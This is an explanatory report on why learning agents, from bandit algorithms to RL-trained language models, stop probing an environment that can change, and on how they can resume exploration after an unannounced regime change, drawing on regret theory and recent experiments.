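# Re-engagement after regime change: why learned exploration can stop too early and how agents restart inquiry

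## What happens when an agent stops checking a world that can change?

A learning agent, which may be a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program, finds out how its surroundings behave by acting and observing the results. Testing usually takes time or money, or gives a worse result than the agent could have had by sticking to what it knew. Agents therefore test selectively, and most test less as they grow surer of the answer. This saves effort at little risk if the world stays the same, but if the world can change, an agent that has stopped testing may keep acting on an answer that no longer holds, without seeing any reason to doubt it.

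In what this report calls the inspection example, an agent runs a machine every day. The machine is either safe or dangerous, but it produces the same goods at the same speed either way. Only an inspection can tell the two conditions apart, and each inspection costs money. The agent inspects often at first but always finds the machine safe, so it inspects less often and eventually stops. Later, a part cracks. The machine runs as before until it fails and causes harm that an inspection would have prevented.

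The failure unfolds in a fixed order, and no step looks foolish at the time. The first stage is selective probing. A probe is an action taken mainly to learn the current state or rule, usually at some sacrifice, and the agent inspects the machine only while it thinks the information is worth that sacrifice. The second stage is convergence. Each clean result makes the agent surer that the machine is safe, so another inspection is less likely to change what it does. The third stage is silence, when the agent has stopped inspecting and has only output figures to go by, which are easy to misread as good news. A hundred days of normal output after the last inspection are very weak evidence of the machine's condition, because a machine with a cracked part would have turned out the same goods on nearly all of those days.

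The regime changes while the agent is not checking. A regime is a period during which the hidden rule or hazard stays the same, and a regime change is an unannounced switch to another regime. The resulting loss goes undetected. Once the part cracks, the agent runs a risk that it would refuse if it knew about it, and the risk has no visible effect until the machine fails.

The cracked part is a hidden hazard, a source of loss that the agent's ordinary observations do not reveal in time. The agent that keeps the machine running is in a state of false calm, meaning that a change has occurred that matters to its decision, but it acts as if the old regime still held and does not probe. If it resumes inspections after largely stopping them, that is re-engagement. "False calm" and "re-engagement" are descriptive labels, not standard technical terms, so searching for them will not turn up the relevant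 research.

Aircraft have the same problem. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule of the US Federal Aviation Administration, covers, among other things, latent failures, which occur without anyone detecting them or any instrument indicating them. A latent failure may do no harm until a second failure occurs, but the combination can be catastrophic. Earlier regulations did not require inspections for significant latent failures, although the industry already carried them out. The new rule requires applicants for aircraft design certification to include the necessary maintenance tasks in the aircraft's airworthiness limitations. An inspection that is due on a set date, whatever the mechanic thinks of the part, is an example of forced exploration, which means probing on a schedule that does not depend on what the agent currently believes.

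### Three faults that look alike

At least three different faults could leave an investigator with a broken machine and an agent that carried on too long. The agent may not have inspected the machine, as in the story above. It may have inspected the machine, found an odd reading and blamed a faulty gauge. Or it may have recognised the crack and replaced the part, then gone back to running the machine at the old speed, even though whatever cracked the old part will crack the new one too. Compulsory inspections help an agent that does not look, but they do little for one that explains away what it finds. An agent that replaces the part without relearning how to run the machine needs a different kind of help.

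Forcing an agent to probe more tests whether too little probing explains its failures. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on eight language models acting as agents, which chose actions and received feedback over many rounds. A hidden rule determined which of four actions was best in each case, and it changed without notice partway through an episode. The agents could probe the rule by querying cases of their own design. When probing was compulsory, the average number of distinct probes rose from 33.9 to 53.8, yet accuracy fell by about two points. When earlier cases were instead left in view, so that evidence accumulated without any effort by the agent, accuracy rose by 9.4 points on average. Reluctance to probe therefore cannot explain most of the shortfall. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents chose uninformative probes, though they did not measure probe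 quality directly.

Their results show signs of all three faults. After the change, GPT-6-Luna repeated fewer than one of its old probes per episode on average, and it scored 10 out of 100 at identifying what had changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash repeated more probes than Gemini-3.8-Flash (about 16 against about 10) but scored lower on the same measure (45 against 64). There was also partial relearning. Each rule change replaced one relevant factor and reversed the direction of another, and in 17.7% of episodes the agents reported the replacement correctly but missed the reversal, against 4.1% for the opposite mistake. The data do not separate the faults cleanly, because these are averages over many episodes and an agent that learned only part of the old rule will also miss changes in the rest.

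A much simpler learner shows the failure to relearn almost in isolation. *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) describes a program on a nine-by-nine grid with a reward in one corner. The program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action has proved in each position, and it tried random actions at a rate that faded with time. Every 300 episodes, the reward moved to the opposite corner. The program needed about 256 episodes to settle on a good route again after the first change, and it did not manage to within the 300 episodes after later ones. Its collapsing rewards made each change visible, but the rate of random actions depended only on time, so the collapse did not raise it. A version that returned to full exploration whenever a statistical test flagged a shift in its rewards recovered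 after every change, in 136 to 175 episodes on average.

### Exploration, regret and belief

An agent has to balance exploration, which means acting to learn, against exploitation, which means acting on what it has already learned. Suppose a worker has two cafés opposite her office. She has eaten well at café A and can go back there or try café B, but she learns about a café only on the days she eats there. This is a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, and sees only the payoff of the arm it picks. If the payoffs or rules change over time, the environment is non-stationary. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) states that effective algorithms for fixed environments quickly concentrate on the best actions and rarely try the others, so they can miss changes in the actions they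 have dropped.

In the café example, the worker explores by eating somewhere else, so the same choice determines both her lunch and what she learns. The agent with the machine can inspect it and keep running it, and the inspection provides only information. Barilla (2025), in *When and what to learn in a changing world*, makes the same distinction between experimentation and costly information acquisition, and points out that beliefs can follow similar paths in the two settings for different reasons.

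Regret is the payoff that an agent loses relative to some benchmark, and a good deal depends on which benchmark one picks. Say café A serves a good lunch, worth 1, for fifty days and a bad one, worth 0, for the next fifty, while café B does the reverse. A worker who eats at A throughout collects 50. The best single café, held fixed for all hundred days, also yields 50, so by the ordinary measure her regret is zero. Dynamic regret compares her instead with someone who always picks the option that is best at that moment. That person collects 100, and her dynamic regret is 50. Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić (2022), in *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, define the quantity in this way. Over T steps it is

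dynamic regret = Σ [μ*(t) − μ(t)], for t = 1, …, T,

where μ*(t) is the expected payoff of the best arm at step t and μ(t) that of the arm the agent chose. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) contains an example with the same moral: an algorithm can come close to the best fixed action and still fall behind the moving benchmark by an amount that grows in proportion to time. An agent in false calm can look faultless by the ordinary measure.

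Not every change should count against such an agent. If A's lunches get slightly worse but remain better than B's, the worker has no reason to switch. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore measure a problem's difficulty by how often a different arm becomes the best, whereas earlier work mostly counted every change in the payoffs.

Even an agent that plays optimally can also accumulate dynamic regret. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, describe a choice between an arm that pays off 80% of the time and an arm whose chance of paying is either 0 or 1, redrawn at random from time to time. If the redraw happens at every step, nobody can predict the second arm, which pays half the time on average. The best an agent can do is take the first arm and earn an average of 0.8 per step. The benchmark is calculated using the current draw and averages 0.9, so the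 agent's dynamic regret grows by 0.1 per step indefinitely. Large dynamic regret is therefore a reason to look for a fault in an agent, but doesn't establish one by itself.

Belief updating is the rule by which observations change an agent's beliefs, which in turn affect what it does next. Meacham and Bergstrom (2015) illustrate this in *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* with a fox that digs at burrows. The fox gets a payoff of 1 for a rabbit and −1 for a badger. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good country and three quarters in bad country, and the fox initially considers the two equally likely. Finding one badger raises its probability of being in bad country from 50% to 75%. The next dig then has an expected payoff of −0.25, but the optimal fox still digs because finding a rabbit would restore the prospect of many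 good meals. If it finds a rabbit, the probability returns to 50%. If it then finds two badgers in a row, the probability rises to 90% and the fox stops digging. It learns nothing more, so its belief stays at 90% for the rest of its life.

A frozen belief is correct in the fox's world, because good country never turns bad. Where change is possible, belief ought to move even when no observation arrives. Barilla models a hidden state that switches between two values at random while a decision-maker pays for each look at it. Between looks, a belief p drifts towards π, the share of time that the state spends at one of the values in the long run:

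p(t) = π + (p − π)e^(−λt),

where λ is the total rate of switching. With λ at 0.1 per month, for instance, the distance between the belief and the long-run average halves about every seven months. An operator who reasoned like this would trust the last clean inspection less with every week that passed.

So false calm can arise in two ways. The operator may assume the machine never changes and stay as confident as they were after the last inspection. Or they may expect changes and grow less confident over time, but still decide that another inspection isn't worthwhile. Stopping for good can even be the best policy. Barilla proves that optimal information-gathering in this setting eventually either stops or settles into a cycle, and that in some cases a person who starts out poorly informed never looks at all, while a better-informed one would keep looking forever.

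A change can be abrupt, as when a road closes overnight, or it can be a gradual drift, as when the road's surface wears away. The change in the inspection example is abrupt, which is the kind that the idea of a regime fits best. Drift can be hard to notice because two inspections a week apart may look nearly identical even when the machine has changed a great deal over the past year.

Several established fields work on these questions. Research on non-stationary bandits studies how to choose among arms whose payoffs change. Change detection, an older branch of statistics, develops ways to raise an alarm soon after a stream of data changes while keeping false alarms rare. It assumes that data keep arriving, which does not hold in the inspection example. Continual reinforcement learning studies agents that learn from reward over a long life. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*,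 by Abel, Barreto and colleagues, defines the field's problems as those in which the best agents never stop learning. In one of its examples, the environment has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of switching to different rules without any signal. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys a newer branch, on models that keep their parameters fixed and adapt only through the history in their context. It sorts problems by what changes, how the change unfolds and how well the agent can observe it. The inspection example would fall under delayed feedback, where evidence of the change may arrive only after the agent has made choices it cannot take back.

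### When the danger has gone

An agent can also keep avoiding a danger that has disappeared. If the fox had given up in country that really was bad and the badgers had then moved away, it would never have found out. Denrell and James March described the underlying mechanism in 2001 as the hot stove effect. People stay away from what has hurt them, so they rarely correct an estimate that is too low. The effect can occur without a regime change or complete avoidance. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a learner who samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive and only one more if it is negative. The payoffs have a true average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, but the learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time, because ten later samples dilute a good start and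 only one dilutes a bad start.

An agent that monitors for changes can also miss a change for the better. De la Rosa and colleagues also tested their detector on a simulated traffic light. It detected a rise in traffic but missed a later fall, because the rewards in lighter traffic were within the range of earlier rewards.

Meacham and Bergstrom found that after twenty burrows, 11.1% of their optimal foxes in good country wrongly thought it bad, while only 0.2% of those in bad country wrongly thought it good. Foxes that think the country is bad stop digging and so stop learning, whereas those that wrongly think it good keep digging and soon encounter badgers. The inspection example lacks this correction. Running the machine does not reveal its condition, so a careless operator who keeps it running gathers no more evidence than a cautious one who has shut it down, and can remain wrong until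 it fails.

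## Why do good exploration rules stop probing?

If the world never changes, an agent that keeps testing wastes effort, and good exploration rules avoid that waste. In a new version of the two-café example, the worker's lunches at each café vary from day to day around a fixed average, and B's average is lower than A's by D. She loses D on average each time she eats at B, so her regret is D times the number of lunches she has eaten there. She has to eat some lunches at B to learn that it is worse, but she wants to eat as few as possible.

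Exploring at a fixed rate does badly by this standard. Suppose D is 0.5, and on one day in ten she tosses a coin to choose the café. Over 10,000 days she eats about 500 lunches at B and loses 250. Over the next 10,000 days she loses another 250, although she has long known which café is better. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, point out that any constant rate of random choice makes regret grow in proportion to time. One remedy they analyse is to let the rate fall as 1/t, where t is the current step number. Another is UCB1, which uses no random choice and makes the decline in testing easy to calculate.

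### How often UCB1 returns to a worse option

UCB stands for upper confidence bound. At each step the rule computes an index for every option and picks the option with the highest:

index = average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n),

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that option and ln is the natural logarithm. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the agent tries the option and creeps up while the agent leaves the option alone, so a neglected option always gets another try in the end.

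The number of tries follows from comparing the two indices. Once the worker has settled on A, she has eaten there on nearly all of the t days, so A's bonus is close to zero and its index is close to its true average, μ. B's index is about μ − D + √(2 ln t / n). She goes back to B when the bonus makes up for the gap, that is, when √(2 ln t / n) reaches D. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2 ln t / D².

Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, prove that this is right in the long run for normally distributed payoffs with a standard deviation of 1. Auer and colleagues had earlier proved a looser upper bound that holds at every step. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected number of tries is at most 8 ln t / D² plus a small constant.

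With D at 0.5, the formula becomes n ≈ 8 ln t, which gives about 74 lunches at B by step 10,000. The 75th comes when 8 ln t has risen by 1. That requires t to grow by a factor of e^(1/8), or about 1.133, so the next try is roughly 1,300 steps away. The factor is constant, so the wait between tries grows in proportion to the time already passed.

| Step | Tries of the worse option so far | Approximate wait for the next try |
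|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55 | 130 steps |
| 10,000 | 74 | 1,300 steps |
| 100,000 | 92 | 13,000 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 111 | 130,000 steps |

UCB1 therefore never stops probing, but the waits between probes of a worse-looking option eventually outgrow any fixed period, such as a year of lunches. The waits are longest for the options that have looked worst. If B had trailed A by 1 instead of 0.5, the worker would have eaten at B only 18 times by step 10,000 and would not return for about 6,500 steps.

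These counts are approximate. Han, Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits*, derive a formula that accounts for the small bonus A still has, and it gives about 62 tries by step 10,000 instead of 74. Single runs also vary widely. Fan and Glynn's results imply a standard deviation of about 34 tries at that point, so one worker might try B forty times and another a hundred.

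A cleverer rule could not manage with many fewer tries of the worse option. As Auer and colleagues recount, Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, under mild assumptions, the number of these tries must eventually grow at least as fast as ln t divided by a measure of how much evidence each try provides. For normal payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, that measure is D²/2, so the limit is 2 ln t / D², which is exactly UCB1's rate. At that rate, the worker has lost about 37 by step 10,000, compared with 250 under the coin-tossing rule. A good rule should therefore leave long gaps between tries of the worse option when payoffs don't change.

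### The Bayesian version

A Bayesian agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's average and updates it with every payoff. Thompson sampling, a popular Bayesian rule, draws one value at random from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. Fan and Glynn show that Thompson sampling tries a worse option at the same long-run rate as UCB1. After j tries of the worse option, the chance of choosing it next is roughly e^(−jD²/2). With D at 0.5, each lunch at B cuts the chance of another by about 12%, and after forty lunches the chance is about 1 in 150 per day.

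The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it. Suppose the worker knows A's average, starts with no opinion about B, and finds B's lunches 0.5 worse on average. Another lunch at B can help only if it is good enough to change her mind. After one lunch there, the value of another is about 0.1 for each later day on which she uses the answer. After four lunches it is 0.001, and after ten it is about a billionth. Even over a million later days, a billionth per day adds up to less than the 0.5 she expects to lose by eating at B again.

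This calculation favors stopping too early because a series of lunches could reveal more than a single one can. After ten lunches there is still a 6% chance that B is the better café. After 74 that chance is below 1 in 100,000, leaving almost nothing to learn. Gittins and Wang (1992), in *The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices*, describe the exact solution for an agent that discounts later payoffs at a constant rate. It too gives each option an index, which is the expected payoff plus an adjustment for uncertainty that further tries could resolve. Unlike UCB1's bonus, this adjustment does not grow while the agent stays away. Once it is too small to make up for B's shortfall, the worker can stop going there for good, and occasionally she will have dropped the better café.

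Such a model assumes that the kitchen never changes, so seventy-four lunches eaten ten years ago count as much as seventy-four eaten last month. Barilla's decision-maker may also stop looking, but does so after weighing what they would give up by looking against how quickly their knowledge goes out of date, a comparison the worker with the fixed model never makes.

### Which changes show themselves

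Auer and colleagues mention changing averages only as a possible extension of their work. If the average lunch at A gets worse, the worker has evidence the same day because she is eating there. But if the lunches at B get better, she observes no change because she eats only at A. A delayed or unmeasured harm, such as the crack in the machine, also gives the agent no evidence at the time, even when it comes from the option the agent picks every day.

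Ruling out improvements changes what an algorithm can achieve. Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020), in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, study options whose payoffs can fall but never rise, as when listeners tire of a genre or news goes stale. For each option, their rule computes an index like UCB1's from the last payoff alone, another from the last two, and so on up to the whole record, then uses the lowest. If payoffs only fall, an option's past average cannot understate what it will pay next. Barring unusual luck, each index is therefore an upper bound on what the option will pay next, so a low index is reason enough to leave the option alone. The rule needs no forced exploration, and if payoffs fall in a limited number of steps, its regret can still grow only logarithmically. If payoffs can rise, a bound based on past payoffs is only loosely related to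 the next one, and the logarithmic guarantee is out of reach. However, Seznec and colleagues also show that, for a given total amount of change, worst-case regret grows at the same rate whether or not payoffs can rise.

*Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) mentions another exception, in which all the options change markedly whenever one does. If the two cafés shared a supplier, a sudden change in A's lunches would be a reason to try B again.

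An agent can still be slow to react to a change that shows in its payoffs. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, simulated a version of UCB1, with an exploration bonus half the usual size, on three options over 10,000 steps. Option 1 paid off 50% of the time throughout, and option 2 paid off 30%. Option 3 paid off 40% of the time, except between steps 3,000 and 5,000, when it paid off 90%. Option 3 had trailed option 1 by only 10 percentage points before the rise, so the rule was still trying it often and caught the rise quickly. When option 3 fell back at step 5,000, the rule took a very long time to return to option 1, even though it was receiving the lower payoffs from option 3.

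The delay comes from averaging over the whole record. After two thousand payoffs averaging 0.9, it takes another eight thousand averaging 0.4 to bring the overall average down to 0.5. Two variants of UCB1, one that discounts old payoffs and one that ignores everything outside a recent window, wasted much less time. In a second simulation, where one option's payoff rate rose and fell smoothly around the other's fixed rate, UCB1 failed to track which was better. So if B improves, the worker has no evidence of it, and if A declines, she has plenty but may give it too little weight.

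The same asymmetry explains the hot stove effect, in which estimates that are too low go uncorrected. An improvement at B leaves the worker with an estimate that is too low, and a few unlucky lunches there can do the same. If she overrates a café, she eats there and finds out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, explored the possibility that individuals and organisations are cautious and resist change because they repeat what has worked, which restricts what they can find out about the alternatives. People usually attribute this caution and resistance to traits such as risk aversion.

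UCB1's bonus reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the worker's first lunch at B is worse than A's average by 3, which is rare bad luck, the rule keeps her away until roughly step 200. If her first two lunches there are both that bad, she stays away until roughly step 10,000. If they had been better than A's average by the same amount, she would have gone straight back and soon discovered her mistake. Fan and Glynn trace the worst runs of UCB1 and Thompson sampling to this kind of accident. They note that rules that keep average regret very low carry a considerable risk of very large regret, which arises when the agent underestimates the best option and settles on another. Denrell finds that most Bayesian learners in such settings underestimate an option's expected value, so Bayesian updating doesn't remove the bias either.

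### The price of logarithmic regret

Garivier and Moulines also proved that this problem extends beyond UCB1 to any policy with logarithmic regret in a fixed world. If payoff distributions can change, at moments called breakpoints, such a policy cannot guarantee regret of a smaller order than T / ln T over T steps. Since T / ln T grows almost as fast as T, the policy can lose nearly a constant amount per step.

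The theorem compares two versions of one bandit problem, in which payoffs lie between 0 and some maximum. In the fixed version, option 1 is the best throughout. In the altered version, one of the worse options, K, becomes better than option 1 for a single window of time and then goes back to normal, which makes two breakpoints. The window is a random choice among equal slices of the T steps. If R is the policy's expected regret in the fixed version, then its expected regret in the altered version is at least

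c × T / R,

where c is a constant that depends on the payoff distributions but not on T.

For the result to apply, the expected number of times the policy tries K in the fixed version must lie between 64/(9α) and T/(4α). Here α is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between K's normal payoffs and its improved ones, which measures how much evidence a single payoff gives that K has changed. The lower limit does not depend on T and the upper limit is proportional to it, so a number of tries that grows like ln T satisfies both once T is large enough. Garivier and Moulines prove the result for deterministic policies and remark that it also holds for randomised ones.

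The proof starts by counting how often the policy tries K. In the fixed version, this is about N times, where N is of order ln T. Dividing the T steps into M equal windows gives an average of N/M tries per window. If M is about as large as N, each window is about T/N steps long but contains only about one try on average.

Suppose K improves inside one of the windows. The rewards from all other options stay the same, so the policy can detect the improvement only by trying K during that window. Each try there adds α to the divergence between the records the policy would collect with and without the change. In an average window, the total is only αN/M. A standard inequality then limits how differently the policy can behave in the two cases. If the records are hard to tell apart, the policy must try K about as rarely as it would have without the change.

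A longer window increases the loss from a missed change but gives the policy more chances to detect it. Garivier and Moulines find the best compromise at a window length of order T/N, where the policy chooses the wrong option for about a third of the window or more. With N of order ln T, the loss is of order T / ln T. The missed change need not be subtle. The improvement in K stays the same size as T grows, whereas many worst-case bounds rely on differences that shrink.

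In the café example, suppose B's average rises by 1 just after the worker's visit at step 10,000, making B better than A by 0.5. She then loses 0.5 a day for about 1,300 days, or 650 in total, compared with 37 over all the days before. Nearly all of this loss occurs before she tries B again. Once she does, one typical lunch raises B's index enough to bring her back the next day, and further good lunches keep her there. UCB1 does worse here than the theorem requires. A policy that knew T in advance could spread its few tries evenly, with gaps of about T / ln T. UCB1 makes most of its tries early, so by the calculation above its late gaps are proportional to T, and so is the loss from a change that falls inside one.

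A policy can keep regret near √T in both the fixed and altered versions, although the theorem implies that it cannot achieve a smaller order than √T in both. It must then accept more regret than necessary when nothing changes. According to Besson and colleagues, it must try every option about once every √(AT/Υ) steps, where A is the number of options and Υ the number of breakpoints. For two cafés and two breakpoints in 10,000 days, ignoring constants, that means eating lunch at B about every 100 days, whereas UCB1 would by then be waiting 1,300 days.

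The √T figure doesn't depend on the number of changes or options. Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, call it loose for that reason and prove a worst-case bound that grows like √(ANT), where N is now the number of changes. They also prove a much smaller bound, of order AN ln(T/N), for problems in which the best option always leads by a clear margin. They suspect that no algorithm can reach this smaller bound, because an agent that knew when the changes happened could satisfy it too, but the question remains open.

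All of these are worst-case results. Garivier and Moulines show that some change would make a logarithmic policy perform badly. They choose which option improves and by how much to produce this result, but leave the date to chance. They do not show that ordinary changes, some of which leave the best option the same, are as damaging. The argument also assumes bandit feedback, meaning that the worker learns about an option only by trying it. If a colleague ate at B every day and talked about it, the worker could learn about B without going there, and the number of visits would no longer limit what the worker could learn.

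For the same reason, the theorem does not apply directly to the machine, which the operator can inspect and run on the same day. But the counting argument still applies, since only an inspection can reveal the crack before the machine fails. If the operator inspects about ln T times in T days, there must be a stretch of at least roughly T / ln T days without an inspection. A crack that forms at the start of that stretch stays hidden until its end unless the machine fails first. Whether that is too long depends on the cost of an inspection and the harm from a failure, neither of which is in the theorem.

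## Why do trained policies stop seeking information?

UCB1 spaces out its probes using an explicit formula. An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has no such formula and instead follows a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action in a given situation. Training adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. How much the trained agent probes therefore depends on what was rewarded in training, and probing can disappear in at least four ways.

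Most experiments on this question keep the task fixed, so they can show that agents stop exploring too early but not that they miss a regime change. A few change the task while the agent is still learning, but hardly any do so after training, when an agent with a fixed network can respond only through what it observes and remembers.

### Randomness that fades

Researchers measure how spread out a policy is by its entropy,

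H = −Σ p ln p,

where the sum runs over the possible actions and p is the probability of each. With two actions, entropy is 0.69 if the policy picks them equally often and 0.06 if it picks one of them 99% of the time.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop through which training tends to lower entropy. When an action succeeds, it becomes more likely, so the agent tries the alternatives less often and they have fewer chances to succeed. In one training run of a search agent built on a language model, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

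The loop is slow to reverse. Suppose the operator in the inspection example is a policy that inspects with probability p. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each update shifts the preference for inspecting, on average, in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (payoff from inspecting − payoff from not inspecting).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. If inspections became worthwhile, a policy that inspects 1% of the time would at first move towards them about 25 times more slowly than one that inspects half the time.

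A policy's entropy should fall somewhat as the agent learns what works. *Long-MDR* (2026), on agents for long research tasks, therefore separates ordinary convergence from premature collapse, in which entropy drops sharply while reward is still below the level the agent could reach. Its remedy is to resume training from a saved checkpoint with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy spread out. The size of the bonus matters. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a standard method collapsed without a bonus, but with one its entropy exploded and the policy became unstable. Sampling actions more randomly only postpones the collapse, according to findings cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025).

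The tasks in these runs stayed fixed. If the task changes, an agent that has converged has to start exploring again. *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that has no memory and earns +1 or −1 by reaching coloured squares. The agent must lower its entropy to settle on the right behaviour, then raise it each time the task changes so that it searches the grid.

In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues (2022) tested two standard algorithms in a world where green items earned +1 and red items −1 until the rewards reversed. DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, takes random actions less often over time and learns from a large store of past experience. It failed under every kind of reversal, abrupt or gradual. It recovered from abrupt reversals only when the researchers restarted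 its random exploration at each change and shrank the store, which had kept supplying examples from the old regime. This fix requires knowing when the changes will come. PPO, which learns only from recent experience, coped better, especially when the rewards reversed gradually over a million steps.

### Curiosity that runs out

Designers often add an intrinsic reward, a bonus that the learning algorithm generates, for instance when the agent visits a rarely seen place or predicts an observation badly. Many of these bonuses shrink with repeated visits or better predictions. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that a shrinking bonus gives the agent no reason to return to a place it has visited often enough, even though the place may have changed since. Dyna-Q+, a program that Richard Sutton described in 1990, was an early exception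 because its bonus for a place grew with the time since the last visit. However, Dyna-Q+ needed a model of its environment to plan the return, and such models are hard to build for large, complex worlds.

A bonus for prediction errors can rise again on its own if the change alters what the agent observes. Steinparz and colleagues also changed the colours of the items and the background every 500,000 steps. PPO failed after the colours changed and recovered as soon as they changed back. With a curiosity bonus, it adapted quickly to the new colours because its prediction errors jumped at each change. The cracked machine would produce no such jump, so an operator who has stopped inspecting would get no bonus for starting again.

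The type of curiosity matters as well. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analyse a machine whose alarm will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent permanently chooses one of two modes, inspection or play. Inspection immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then the display goes dark. Play reveals nothing about the alarm but keeps the display active, showing digits and colours generated by a partly random rule that the agent already knows. Viteri and colleagues worked out which choice maximises each reward.

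| What earns the intrinsic reward | Best startup choice |
|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations, over 64 steps or more | Play |
| Observations that are hard to predict | Play |
| Influence over future observations (empowerment) | Play |
| Information gained about the alarm | Inspect |
| Other measures of how far beliefs about the alarm move | Inspect |

Except in the first row, these results apply when later rewards count for less than earlier ones. The display ranks highest for unpredictability because its colours stay random forever, even though the agent can learn nothing from them.

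Rewards for changes in belief do better here, but not all of them are reliable. In a second example, two of them favour learning three facts one at a time over learning the same three and a fourth all at once. The total reward available for information is also limited. The agent's initial uncertainty about the alarm is two bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Over unlimited time and without discounting, every policy earns exactly two bits on average, whether it inspects or not, because a long silence is also informative, making a later alarm less likely. More generally, an agent with a fixed list of possible worlds can never gain more information about which one it is in than it lacked at the start. This reward runs out unless the agent allows for change, in which case its uncertainty can grow again between observations, as in Barilla's model.

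The alarm environment doesn't test whether an agent keeps watching, because the agent chooses only once, it can hear the alarm in both modes, and the world never changes. Viteri and colleagues also calculate the best policies for each reward without training any agent, so their results don't show which policies a learning algorithm would find.

### Training episodes without a change

An agent can also learn to explore without any bonus, if exploring increases its reward in training. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained a small language model on bandit problems with three arms, using only the rewards from the arms. The arms kept the same reward rates for a block of episodes, and the model could see its recent history. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the model scored 0.70 when blocks lasted 30 episodes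 on average, compared with 0.61 for Thompson sampling. With blocks of one episode, it scored 0.04, indistinguishable from random choice. Even with long blocks, it did no better than random when its memory held only 32 tokens, the units of text a language model processes.

So the model learned to explore when it could use the answer later. By the same logic, if the rule never changes within a training episode, checking an answer again never helps, and training favours agents that look once and then stop. *MELD* (2020) describes a constant task throughout each episode as the standard setting for meta-reinforcement learning, which trains agents on many tasks so that they adapt quickly to new ones. The tasks in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (2021) do change, but only between episodes. The usual evaluations can also miss the problem. Run and Ding note that success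 on new tasks doesn't show that an agent can recover from a shift.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, varied how often rules changed in training. They built text puzzles in which, for example, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world the key never works and the hammer does. A failed attempt always produces the same message, so the player cannot tell bad luck from a changed rule. If the rule changes in a share ν of games, the probability that it has changed after k failures is

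ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k).

Switching to the hammer is the better bet once the probability that the rule has changed exceeds about 44%. That takes one failure if the rule changes in 30% of games and two if it changes in 5%. By the same formula, it takes five if the rule changes in 0.1% of games, and no number of failures is enough if the rule never changes.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games played by a scripted player that switched with exactly this probability. They then trained the models further by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for leaving the room in time.

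| Rule changes in | Failures so far | Probability that it has changed | Models switch, before reinforcement learning | Models switch, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of games | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 5% of games | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |
| 30% of games | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% |

Reinforcement learning made the models more decisive, both in staying with their current choice when that was the better option and in switching when it wasn't.

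Training often failed to teach switching when the example games rarely showed a timely switch. The training method compares a group of attempts at the same puzzle, so it can reinforce switching only if at least one attempt in the group switches and wins. A run needed about 35 such groups to have an even chance of learning to switch. When the player in the example games switched in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 training runs with small groups learned to switch. When it switched in one of every 232 or less often, none of 90 runs did, and the models' remaining tendency to switch fell by a quarter to a half. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had previously been too rare. Learning was nearly all or nothing, with 138 of 210 runs learning to switch on none of the nine rules tested and 53 on all nine.

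In these puzzles, the world is fixed before the player meets the obstacle, and each failure is visible. They test whether an agent gives up a habit that has started to fail, but in false calm the agent's habit still seems to work.

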